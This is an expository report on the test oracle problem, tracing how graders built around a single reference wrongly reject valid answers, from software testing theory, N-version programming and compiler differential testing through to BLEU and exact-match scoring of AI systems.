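# The test oracle problem in AI evaluation: when a single reference marks valid answers wrong

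## What a test oracle is, and the two ways it can err

In software testing, a test oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program behaved acceptably. It can be a person reading a printout, a line of code that compares two numbers, or a second program that does the same job. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one that testers can trust. It is easy to run a program on a million inputs, but working out what it should have done on each of them can take a great deal of effort, and for many programs nobody has the right answers in advance.

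A common workaround is to compare every answer with one that somebody already has. This works well when only one answer is right, but it will mark some valid answers wrong when the task allows several. The same problem occurs in artificial intelligence, because a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) needs an easy way to pass or fail a language model's output. The main modern example is the coding benchmark, where the tests that grade a model's work usually come from one accepted fix.

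*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, set out to give the field a common vocabulary. A test applies a stimulus to a program, called the system under test, and observes a response. The survey defines both terms broadly, so a stimulus can be a typed input or the contents of a database, and a response can be an output, a running time or even the heat the machine gives off. A test oracle is a function that takes a sequence of stimuli and responses and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it is not. The function is partial, so it may return no verdict for some sequences.

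An oracle needs a source for its verdicts. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate this with a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. The program correctly returns false for 1900, but an oracle can confirm this only by applying the rule that century years must be divisible by 400 to be leap years. That rule might come from a written description, a person, or another implementation of the same function. Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how far anyone should trust the verdict, but this is a conceptual claim and they did not measure it.

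A specification states what a program must do. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) uses "specification" more strictly, to mean the true requirements, which a document may record badly. If the two differ, a program can satisfy everything in the document and still do the wrong thing, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an oracle that rejects it is wrong.

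A specification may also permit more than one result. Gyori, Lambeth and colleagues call such specifications underdetermined and see advantages in them, because a library's developers can later change how it works without breaking any promise to its users. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, suggest treating a requirement as a set of permitted implementations. A reference is the one output, program or end state that an oracle treats as correct, so at best it is one member of that set. Any other member is a valid alternative, which meets the specification but differs from the reference. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that sorts objects by a key. Two objects with the same key can come out in either order unless the requirement specifies one, so a test that expects a particular order may reject a valid program.

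### Soundness and completeness

Barr and colleagues describe an oracle's mistakes by comparing a real oracle D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Nobody has G except in trivial cases, but it makes two definitions possible. Let a stand for an observed behaviour of the system under test.

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a). Whatever the oracle accepts really is correct.
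- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a). Whatever is correct, the oracle accepts.

An oracle is incomplete if it rejects even one valid alternative, because completeness requires G(v) ⇒ D(v) for every answer v. A valid alternative meets the specification, so G(v) is true, but it differs from the reference, so an oracle that requires a match returns D(v) = false.

An oracle that accepts only exact copies of the reference is sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong result, provided the reference is correct and the comparison covers everything that matters. An oracle that accepts everything is complete, because it never rejects a correct result, but it catches no faults. Staats and colleagues make this point against an earlier theory of testing that did not require oracles to be able to find faults. Real oracles are often neither sound nor complete. One that checks only some of a program's outputs will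 miss faults in the rest, and it may still be too strict about the outputs it does check.

Staats and colleagues give an example of an oracle that fails a correct program. The oracle expects 1⅓ and the program prints 1.3334, which is accurate enough for the application. They report that researchers often assume oracles are complete, meaning that they never fail a correct program, when studying how well testing works. Their own method for ranking oracles relies on the same assumption, and they note that ranking incomplete oracles would need a different approach that allows for false alarms. Their method therefore offers little help in choosing between two graders that both reject valid answers.

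Liang and colleagues propose a way to measure both kinds of error a test suite can make. An evaluator runs the suite on two pools of programs, one that independent checks have shown to be correct and one with known faults. RejectLegal is the share of correct programs that fail, and DetectFault is the share of faulty programs that fail. They want the two reported together because a suite may score well on DetectFault partly by failing almost everything. Both measures depend on which programs are in the pools. If every correct program resembles the reference, RejectLegal will be near zero however strict the suite is.

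### Three jobs, two correct orders

Suppose a scheduling program has to put three jobs in order. The specification requires jobs a and b to come before job c but allows a and b in either order. The reference prints "a, b, c", and the program under test prints "b, a, c".

One oracle compares the two strings and fails the program because they differ. Another checks that a and b both come before c, and passes it. Three jobs have six possible orders, two of which satisfy the specification. The equality check accepts only one of those two, so it is sound but incomplete. The constraint check accepts both and rejects the other four. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the constraint check "permits parallel activities" because it accepts different permutations of the same events.

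The number of correct orders can grow quickly with the number of jobs. If ten jobs must all precede an eleventh, with no other constraint, 3,628,800 orders are correct, but the reference matches only one.

A constraint check can miss errors unless somebody writes down every constraint. The check just described would also pass "a, b, b, c", which runs job b twice, because nobody thought it necessary to state that each job should run once. A reference output reflects that requirement, along with every other requirement its maker took for granted and some accidental details that nobody required. Replacing a reference with a list of constraints can therefore turn a completeness problem into a soundness problem.

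Real test suites contain the same mistake as the equality check. *Domain-Specific Fixes for Flaky Tests with Wrong Assumptions on Underdetermined Specifications* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in Quarkus, an open-source Java project, that required a set of compiler flags in the order −b, −a and failed when they appeared as −a, −b. The flags were stored in a type of Java collection that guarantees no order. To find such tests, the researchers used a tool called NonDex, which shuffles results within the limits that the Java documentation allows. Across 200 open-source projects, they found 275 tests that failed for similar reasons. Many would normally pass, because the installed version of Java happens to produce the order they require.

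Zhang and colleagues repaired these tests in two broad ways. In one project they fixed the oracle by replacing a check for exact order with one that accepts any order. In Quarkus they left the oracle as strict as before and changed the program's collections so that their order became predictable. They tried the first repair where they could, reasoning that an unpredictable order in the program is not necessarily an error. A developer who controls both the program and its tests can choose either repair, but neither is possible for someone who cannot see the tests that will grade their work.

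### One event with two opposite names

Software testers and AI researchers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. For a tester, a positive is a test that reports a fault. *GAssert* (2021) presents a tool for improving assertions, which are conditions written into a program that should hold as it runs. In line with the testers' usage, it defines a false positive as a correct program state in which the assertion fails. A false negative is a test result that misses a defect, according to imbus' *false negative result*, an entry from the testing profession's standard glossary.

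In AI papers, a positive is usually an answer that the grader marks correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the automatic checkers that reward models during training, defines a false positive as rewarding an incorrect response and a false negative as rejecting a correct one. Even testers use these terms inconsistently. Liang and colleagues found a benchmark for generated tests that uses "false positive" for faulty programs that pass.

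In this report, a grader is whatever passes or fails an AI system's output, whether that is a test suite, a matching rule, a person or another model. Its two possible errors are wrongful rejection, which is failing a valid output, and wrongful acceptance, which is passing an invalid one.

| What happens | Usual name among testers | Usual name in AI papers | Plain term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct result fails | false positive | false negative | wrongful rejection |
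| A wrong result passes | false negative | false positive | wrongful acceptance |

### How the two errors change a score

A benchmark score is normally the share of results that pass. Call this observed pass rate o, and let p be the true success rate, the share of results that really are correct. Let r be the rate of wrongful rejection among correct results and a the rate of wrongful acceptance among wrong ones. (The letter a now stands for a rate, no longer for a behaviour or a job.)

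Correct results make up a share p of the total, and 1 − r of them pass. Wrong results make up the remaining 1 − p, and a share a of them pass. Adding the two groups gives

o = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

and solving for p gives

p = (o − a) / (1 − r − a)

provided that r + a is less than 1. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 and apply it to language models that act as graders. The algebra is the same for a test suite or a matching rule.

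In a hypothetical example, a system actually succeeds on 80% of tasks (p = 0.80), and the grader rejects 20% of correct results (r = 0.20) and accepts 5% of wrong ones (a = 0.05). Correct results contribute 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 to the score and wrong ones contribute 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, for a total of 0.65. A perfect system (p = 1) would score only 0.80, so someone reading the leaderboard would think it still failed a fifth of the tasks.

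Lee and colleagues show that the score is too high when the true success rate p is below a / (a + r) and too low when p is above it. For the illustrative grader that threshold is 0.20, so a system that succeeds 20% of the time scores exactly 0.20 because the two errors cancel. Wrongful rejection lowers the score more for stronger systems, since they have more correct results to lose. The same strict grader could therefore go unnoticed for years and then, as systems improve, become the main thing holding scores down.

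*TinyV* (2025) reports that language models checked about 226,000 responses that a rule-based grader had marked wrong and judged 38.5% of them correct. Because that figure is a share of the rejected responses, calculating r, the share of correct responses that were rejected, also requires knowing how many correct responses the grader accepted. With the illustrative grader, r is 0.20 whether p is 0.80 or 0.20, but wrongful rejections make up about 46% of all rejections in the first case and only 5% in the second.

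The value of r often differs between systems, so a strict grader can change their ranking as well as their scores. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which affect correct answers regardless of what they look like, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format. A grader built around one reference is almost bound to make systematic errors, because it rejects correct answers that don't resemble the reference.

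In another illustrative example, two systems both have p = 0.80 and a = 0.05. The first tends to write the way the reference's author did, so its r is 0.05. The second solves the same share of tasks in a different way, so its r is 0.25. The first scores 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77 and the second 0.60 + 0.01 = 0.61. A reader would see a 16-point difference in ability between two systems that are equally good.

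Correcting both scores with a single average value of r makes this worse. With r = 0.15, the formula gives 0.90 for the first system and 0.70 for the second, a gap of 20 points, because dividing by 1 − r − a enlarges the existing difference.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case from the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but when two language models graded the answers, Gemma 3 scored 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen 2.5. The graders erred in both directions, so wrongful rejection alone does not explain the reversal. As in the example, their error rates depended on which model's answers they were grading. Applying a shared correction to both models widened Gemma 3's deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. A method that used human labels collected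 separately for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, roughly three times the true gap.

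## 1978–2011: software testers compare programs with other programs

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, according to Barr and colleagues. Testing methods of the period generally assumed that a tester had a usable oracle. Elaine Weyuker disputed that assumption in 1982, in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. She called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in theory but would take too much effort to use.

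She described three classes of non-testable program. Some programs are written to find an answer that nobody has, such as the result of a long simulation. Others produce so much output that nobody can check all of it. In the third class, the tester has misunderstood the specification and checks the output against that mistaken version.

A tester who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will fail the leap-year program if it correctly classifies 1900 as a common year, and pass it if it classifies 1900 as a leap year. Running more tests will not help, because the tester will judge every result by the same belief. This problem is harder to notice than a missing oracle, because the tester has an oracle and trusts it.

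Weyuker also pointed out that a tester can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. She called this a partial oracle, and one of her examples was a program that computes sin 42°. A tester who doesn't know the value can still work out that it lies between sin 30° = 0.5 and sin 45° ≈ 0.7071, because the sine increases from 0° to 90°. A program that prints 0.75 is therefore wrong.

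That check would still pass a program that prints 0.6, but a little geometry makes it much stricter. The graph of the sine bends downward over this range, so it lies above the straight line joining its points at 30° and 45° and below the line that touches it at 45°. At 42°, these lines have heights of 0.6657 and 0.6701, and the true value, about 0.6691, is between them. A program that prints 0.668 would be wrong and would still pass, but the tester can be sure that anything well outside this interval is an error.

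An interval also suits numerical programs. Weyuker remarked that numerical computation rarely has a single correct answer, because the aim is usually an approximation close enough to the exact value. A tester who looked up 0.6691 in a table and required an exact match would fail a program that printed 0.669131, which is more accurate.

### Pseudo-oracles and majority votes

Davis and Weyuker proposed testing programs that have no oracle against a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to the same specification. Barr and colleagues mention having a different team write the second program, or writing it in a different programming language. The tester runs both programs on the same input and compares the outputs. Nobody has to know the right answer, so only the available computer time limits the number of tests.

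Engineers who built fault-tolerant systems applied the same idea to programs in use. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed, N teams write the same program independently. The system runs all the versions in parallel and acts on the output that most of them produce. Barr and colleagues express the voting rule with a threshold t. The system accepts the most common output if at least t versions produce it. With three versions, a majority vote sets t = 2. If t equals the number of versions, they must all agree, and with two versions this is the pseudo-oracle.

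Some transport systems used two versions. The Airbus A310 had a pair of programs controlling its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected after a delay if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways used a pair for signalling in the Gothenburg area, and a disagreement turned the signals red. Both systems could fall back on a safe state, so an unnecessary alarm would mainly cause inconvenience. In an N-version system with no safe state, the vote has to produce an answer.

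The case for voting rests on a simple calculation. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and that a failure in one makes failure in the others no more likely. The chance that at least two fail together is

3(0.001)²(0.999) + (0.001)³ ≈ 0.000003

or three in a million. Some advocates concluded that the individual versions would need less testing than a single program would. One suggestion was that customers could buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

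A majority can still agree on a wrong answer. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, proposed a reliability model that treats correctness and agreement separately. If two of three versions get a yes-or-no question wrong, they necessarily give the same wrong answer and win the vote. When the output is a long number, two faulty versions may give different numbers, and the lack of a majority is then at least some sign of a fault.

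### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program in Pascal from one specification. The program takes simulated radar reflections, checks them against 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment, with a different set for each version so that the screening would not remove the same fault from all of them.

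Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random inputs. Nobody could have worked out that many answers by hand, so they compared the outputs with those of a twenty-eighth version, called the gold program. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and they recorded a failure if any result differed from the gold program's or if the version crashed. By this measure the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, slightly under 1%.

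The failures were not independent, however. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, independence implies that the chance of no version failing on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance of exactly one failing is

P₁ = P₀ [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The chance that two or more versions fail on the same test is then 1 − P₀ − P₁, which at the observed failure rates comes to about 126 tests in a million. Two or more versions actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51), when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

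The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved versions from both universities, which counts against the explanation that students at the same university had learned the same bad habits. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Whether programs are used for voting or as pseudo-oracles, their agreement on a difficult input is therefore weaker evidence than a calculation that assumes independence implies, and difficult inputs are the ones testers most want to check.

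Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson later reported that groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the groups would have failed on only about one input in a million.

Algirdas Avizienis and several of his former students blamed Knight and Leveson's result on a casual programming process and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions had failed less often than the critics' own, in the experiments for which the critics had published failure rates. They found no evidence that the critics had tested independence. A NASA group had tested it with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson had claimed only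 that independence did not hold for the program they studied, not that N-version programming never works.

AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents from several companies and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening. On a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference, and many pairs of versions from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still helped, as it had in 1986. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three.

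Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but judging by their figures, the main cause seems to have been an ordinary mistake in geometry. The Rust versions failed on only two of the 15 conditions, both of which concern whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. On 419 of the 429 tests with shared failures, at least two Rust versions failed. The usual mistake was to compute the circle that passes through all three points, when a smaller one may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is enough. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, and a program that returns "no" is wrong under any reading of the requirement.

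### Correct programs that disagree

Knight and Leveson studied programs that fail together, but a vote can also go wrong when no program has failed. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson analysed such a case in *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software* (1989), having first described it in 1987. Computers store most real numbers to a limited number of digits, so two correct programs that do the same calculation in a different order can get slightly different results. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it matters a great deal if the programs then compare their results with a threshold and do something different on each side.

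Suppose a control program computes a pressure reading and opens a valve if the reading is 0.5 or more. The specification allows an error of up to 0.000001 in the reading, and the exact value is 0.5. One version computes 0.4999999 and another computes 0.5000001, both within the permitted error. The first version keeps the valve closed and outputs 0 because its reading is below 0.5. The second goes on to calculate how far the valve should open and outputs 80, meaning 80%. A permitted difference of 0.0000002 between the readings has led to very different outputs.

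When two versions disagree, there is no majority. A third version's result must also fall on one side of the threshold, so it may agree with one of the first two and outvote the other, and the system will treat a correct program as faulty. If the two versions that opened the valve later split at another threshold, all three outputs will differ, and the vote will fail even though every version meets its specification.

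A voter that ignores small differences cannot fix this, because 0 and 80 are not close. Rounding before the comparison only moves the point at which a tiny difference changes the decision. Rounded to six decimal places, 0.4999999 and 0.5000001 both become 0.500000, and the two versions agree. But 0.4999994 becomes 0.499999 and 0.4999996 becomes 0.500000, so two values that were on the same side of the threshold are now on different sides. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that nobody can guarantee consistent decisions from versions that make such comparisons independently.

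Knight and Leveson had already tried to keep rounding differences out of their experiment, because in an earlier study of the same missile problem at the Research Triangle Institute, small differences in the order of computation had made versions appear to fail. They gave every student a function that compares real numbers to limited precision and told them to use it for all real-number comparisons. Four of the 27 versions still disagreed with the gold program in borderline cases, because they compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles.

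Comparing angles is equivalent to comparing their cosines only with unlimited precision, because the cosine barely changes near zero. Angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians differ at five decimal places, but their cosines both round to 1.00000. Knight and Leveson counted comparing cosines as a fault and blamed a poor understanding of numerical analysis. That seems fair given what the specification required, though a programmer who knew only the mathematics would have had good reason to think the two methods interchangeable. Counting it as a fault hardly affects Knight and Leveson's main result, because it made more than one version fail on the same test only eight times.

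The 2026 repetition contains a clearer case of a specification that allows two methods. Ron and colleagues found that the specification did not settle whether a program should measure the interior angle at a point or the angle on the other side. The two angles add up to a full turn. Their reference program checked whether the interior angle was below π − ε, where ε is a small margin. Some versions written by Google's Gemini model checked whether the other angle was above π + ε. In exact arithmetic, these conditions are equivalent.

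The supplied comparison function, however, treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a certain proportion. If that proportion is one part in a million and ε is 0.01, the function ignores differences of up to 0.00000313 around the lower threshold and up to 0.00000315 around the higher one. When an interior angle is 0.00000314 below its threshold, the reference program treats it as smaller, but the other method treats its own angle as equal to the threshold and returns the opposite answer. Ron and colleagues recorded such disagreements as failures, even though they describe the specification as ambiguous on this point. At most ten of the 429 shared failures could come from this ambiguity alone, given how many involved the circle conditions, but an individual version's failure count may include some valid behaviour.

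Correct versions may differ for reasons other than limited precision. Two versions of the three-job scheduler, for example, could print different correct orders, and extra precision would not make them agree. In *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, Pullum considers "multiple correct results" more generally and calls the lack of a way to handle them one of the main limits on using N-version programming in practice.

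### Differential testing and the C standard

Testers can tolerate some false alarms if a person investigates each one. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes doing this on a large scale. In differential testing, testers run the same input through several implementations and examine any disagreement. McKeeman and colleagues at the computer company DIGITAL used it on compilers, which translate source code into programs a machine can run. They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and looked for outputs that differed.

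Most tests produced no difference and used only computer time. When a test did produce a difference, the system tried to shorten it by deleting statements or simplifying constants, and kept each change if the difference remained. This typically reduced a program of 500 or 600 lines to a few lines, and often took 10,000 compilations or more. A person then read the shortened test and decided whether it exposed a fault that mattered.

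McKeeman warned that two results "may differ and yet still be correct". The C standard leaves many choices to compiler writers, and even where it requires an error message, it does not specify the wording. One way his team dealt with this was to regenerate the test program when outputs differed, replacing each arithmetic operation with a call to a function that checked whether the operation broke the rules of C, for example by shifting a number by more binary places than it has. If it did, compilers were free to handle the program differently, so the system discarded the test.

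They also printed only a few significant digits of decimal numbers to ignore rounding differences. This prevents many false alarms but also hides any real fault that affects only the later digits.

Most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers rather than in DIGITAL's own, so a tester who assumed that the other compilers were right would have blamed the wrong program most of the time. But McKeeman also describes a case in which a new compiler has to match an old one even where the old one is wrong. When a company replaces a compiler, its customers may depend on the way the old one behaves, so the old compiler's output becomes part of the specification and any difference from it is an error.

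Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, made disagreement much more informative by changing the tests. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that have only one permitted result. To do this it has to avoid two kinds of freedom in the 1999 version of the C standard:

- There are 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which the standard sets no requirements at all. An example is adding 1 to the largest integer that a variable can hold.
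- There are 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several options and need not choose the same one each time. An example is the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function.

If evaluating one function argument prints "a" and evaluating another prints "b", a correct compiler may produce a program that prints "ab" or one that prints "ba". Undefined behaviour can even lead to results that contradict each other in ordinary arithmetic. Yang and colleagues report that compilers of the time treated x + 1 > x as always true, yet evaluated the largest integer plus 1 as the most negative integer. Neither result is a fault, because the standard does not define the value of a sum that is too large to store.

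Csmith avoids these cases as it writes each program. It tracks which variables each piece of code may read or change. If it writes an expression that adds p to a function's result, then finds that the function may change p, it discards the function call and tries something else. Where it cannot rule out a problem in advance, it adds a check to the generated program. For example, the program does arithmetic through small functions that prevent overflow. The program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its variables, which testers can use to compare two compilers.

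The standard also lets each compiler choose 114 implementation-defined behaviours, such as the size of an ordinary integer. Yang and colleagues thought it impossible to write realistic C that didn't depend on any of them, so they sorted compilers into roughly three groups by the sizes of their integers and compared only compilers within the same group. Each program had one permitted result within a group, which could differ between groups.

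Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested at some point silently produced wrong code from a valid program. They found no sign of the shared failures seen in N-version programming. No two unrelated compilers ever gave the same wrong output for a Csmith program, so a majority vote reliably identified the faulty one. They hypothesize that this is because most compiler bugs occur in steps that work on an internal form of the program, which varies a lot between compilers. They acknowledge that they would not have noticed a mistake that every compiler made. Still, their result shows that the 1986 finding does not extend to every set of independently written programs.

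The method leaves some compiler behavior untested. Csmith did not generate programs with features such as decimal numbers, text strings or recursion, although Yang and colleagues planned to add some of these. It also never tested what compilers do where the standard permits a choice. If the standard allows a program to print either "ab" or "ba", a compiler that makes it print "aa" is wrong, but finding that error requires an oracle that accepts only the two permitted outputs.

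### Metamorphic testing

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test a program without a reference output or a second program. The tester runs one program several times and checks a relation that must hold between the results. Barr and colleagues use the exponential function as an example. Whatever the value of a,

eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1

so a tester can run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and multiply the outputs. If the product is not 1, the program is wrong, and the tester has learned this without knowing either value.

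Testers had used equations like this before 1998. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) credits Chen and colleagues with extending the idea to relations of any kind. For instance, adding a word to a search query should not increase the number of results. The tester starts with an ordinary test, transforms its input, runs the program again and checks whether the relation holds. Once somebody has found a suitable relation, the rest can be automated, because a computer can generate the starting inputs at random. Finding good relations usually takes knowledge of the subject, and Barr and colleagues call automating that step the biggest challenge for the method.

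A shortest-path program shows how metamorphic testing can allow for valid alternatives. The program receives a map of points joined by links of various lengths and must find the shortest route from x to y. On a large map, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. Chen and colleagues suggest also asking for the route from y to x. If the links work in both directions, the shortest distance must be the same, but Chen and colleagues note that the "path may not be the same". For example, if four equal links form a square with corners A, B, C and D, the program may go from A to C through B and return through D. A test that expected the same route in reverse would reject this correct behaviour. Comparing the distances avoids this error because all shortest routes between two points have the same length.

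The relation has to follow from the specification. If some links are one-way streets, the journey back may be longer and the test would fail a correct program, so Chen and colleagues rule it out for such maps. Rounding can also make a correct program fail. To three decimal places, e⁰·³ is 1.350 and e⁻⁰·³ is 0.741, and their product is 1.00035. A tester who required exactly 1 would reject outputs that are correct to every digit shown, so the check needs a tolerance.

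Metamorphic testing cannot detect an error that preserves the relation being tested. A program that computes 2ᵃ instead of eᵃ will pass the exponential test for every a, because 2ᵃ · 2⁻ᵃ is also 1. A program that returns 1 for every input will also pass. The tester could add the rule that eᵃ · eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ, but both faulty programs satisfy that too. Checking one known value exposes them, because e¹ is about 2.718 and the faulty programs return 2 and 1. A shortest-path program that always doubles the distance also goes undetected, because it gives the same wrong answer in both directions.

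The pseudo-oracle, the vote and the differential test all infer errors from differences between outputs. Let S(x) be the set of results that the specification permits for input x. If S(x) has one member and two programs give different results, at least one of them is wrong. If S(x) has more than one member, both results may be permitted, so the difference alone is not evidence of an error. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing inputs with one permitted result, and Chen and colleagues avoided it by comparing a distance instead of a route. A tester who can change neither the inputs nor the comparison has to find out how many results the specification permits before treating a difference as an error.

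## 2002–2023: translations, answers and database queries scored against references

Csmith's designers could choose test programs with only one permitted result. Language researchers rarely have that option, because even a short sentence has many good translations and a simple question can have several right answers. They also have thousands of outputs to score, so they usually compare each one with a reference that a person has already written. This method penalized valid outputs in machine translation, question answering and database queries, and researchers in each field tried different fixes.

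### Translation and word overlap

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 as an automatic score for machine translation. It measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with one or more human translations, which serve as references. For each length n from one to four words, let pₙ be the share of the machine translation's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in any one reference, so a program cannot score well by repeating "the". The score is

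BLEU = B × ⁴√(p₁p₂p₃p₄)

where B is a penalty for short translations, which could otherwise score well by including only the safest words. B is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference closest to it in length. If the translation has c words and that reference has a larger number L, B is e^(1 − L/c).

Suppose the reference is "the meeting was postponed until next week" and a program writes "they put off the meeting until next week", which means the same thing. Five of its eight words occur in the reference, as do three of its seven two-word sequences and one of its six three-word sequences. None of its five four-word sequences do, so p₄ is 0 and the whole score is 0. The mistranslation "the meeting was not postponed until next week" scores

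⁴√(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5) = 0.50

because most of its word sequences are in the reference.

Adding a second reference, "they put off the meeting to next week", lets the correct paraphrase match sequences from either one, so its four shares rise to 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5, and its score to 0.69.

| Machine translation | BLEU, one reference | BLEU, two references |
|---|---|---|
| they put off the meeting until next week | 0 | 0.69 |
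| the meeting has been delayed until next week | 0 | 0 |
| the meeting was not postponed until next week | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| they put off the meeting was postponed until next week | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Adding the second reference puts the first paraphrase ahead of the mistranslation, but it doesn't raise the score for "has been delayed", because neither human translator used those words. It also raises the score of the garbled sentence in the last row, which joins a piece of one reference to a piece of the other.

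BLEU's designers meant it to score whole collections of text. It adds up the counts of matching word sequences across all the sentences before calculating a score, so one paraphrase that happens not to match the reference does not reduce the score to zero, and many errors average out. They average out less well when one system paraphrases more than another.

Translation researchers have since turned to learned metrics, which are models trained to predict how people would rate a translation. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) names BLEURT and COMET as examples and cites a 2021 comparison in which such metrics agreed with human judgements better than BLEU did. BLEU is still used, however. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports it, alongside other measures,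 for four language models' answers to 11,515 questions from Reddit. All four models scored below 1% on the four-word version of BLEU, which is so little overlap that the scores are almost no help in telling which answers were right.

### Question answering and exact match

The usual rule in question answering was exact match. A benchmark lists one or more accepted answers to each question, and a system's answer passes if it is identical to one of them after normalisation, which typically converts text to lower case and removes punctuation and articles such as "the". Normalisation removes many trivial differences but misses some. For example, deleting the hyphen turns "s-block" into "sblock", which still doesn't match "s block". Normalisation can also remove differences that matter, as when deleting the decimal point turns "1.5" into "15".

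Researchers often reported a softer measure, token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. One question that Bulian and colleagues discuss asks what, other than many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference is "infrequent rain". The answer "rain" has shares of 1 and 1/2, so its F1 is

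2 × 1 × ½ / (1 + ½) = 0.67

even though it is wrong. On another question, "Napoleon" scores 0 because the reference is "Napoleon's".

People have re-graded answers several times to find out how often exact match is wrong. The organisers of EfficientQA, a 2020 question-answering competition, did this for eight leading entries. The questions were real Google searches with up to five reference answers each. Three people rated each answer, and it counted as definitely correct if at least two of them rated it that way. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, report that 13% of the answers that matched no reference were definitely correct by this standard.

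Facebook's FB Hybrid gained 13.5 points from re-grading, while the smallest system gained 5.7. Two pairs of systems changed places. Microsoft's UnitedQA had led FB Hybrid by 54.00% to 53.89%, but the raters put FB Hybrid ahead by 67.38% to 65.80%. Among systems under 500 megabytes, one from University College London and Facebook had led one from the Korean company NAVER by 1.4 points but trailed it by 2.8 after re-grading. This is possibly because the first system answered from a stored list of question–answer pairs that included the benchmark's own training data, so its answers may have resembled the references more closely.

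Min and colleagues also found that people disagree about what counts as correct. One question asked who has the most Super Bowl rings, which could mean a player, a team or anyone including coaches. All three raters recognised the ambiguity, but each gave a different judgement on whether "Pittsburgh Steelers" was acceptable. Human re-grading is a better oracle than a list of strings, but for questions like this one the result depends on who does the grading.

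Bulian and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether an answer could replace the reference. Under their definition, the answer must contain all the relevant information in the reference and add nothing misleading. It may add useful detail, so the reference cannot always replace the answer in turn. Equivalence also depends on the question. If the question is "What types of teachers are retiring the most?", then "secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers". They collected more than 23,000 ratings for SQuAD, a benchmark whose answers are short passages from Wikipedia, and the raters judged 55% of the non-matching pairs equivalent.

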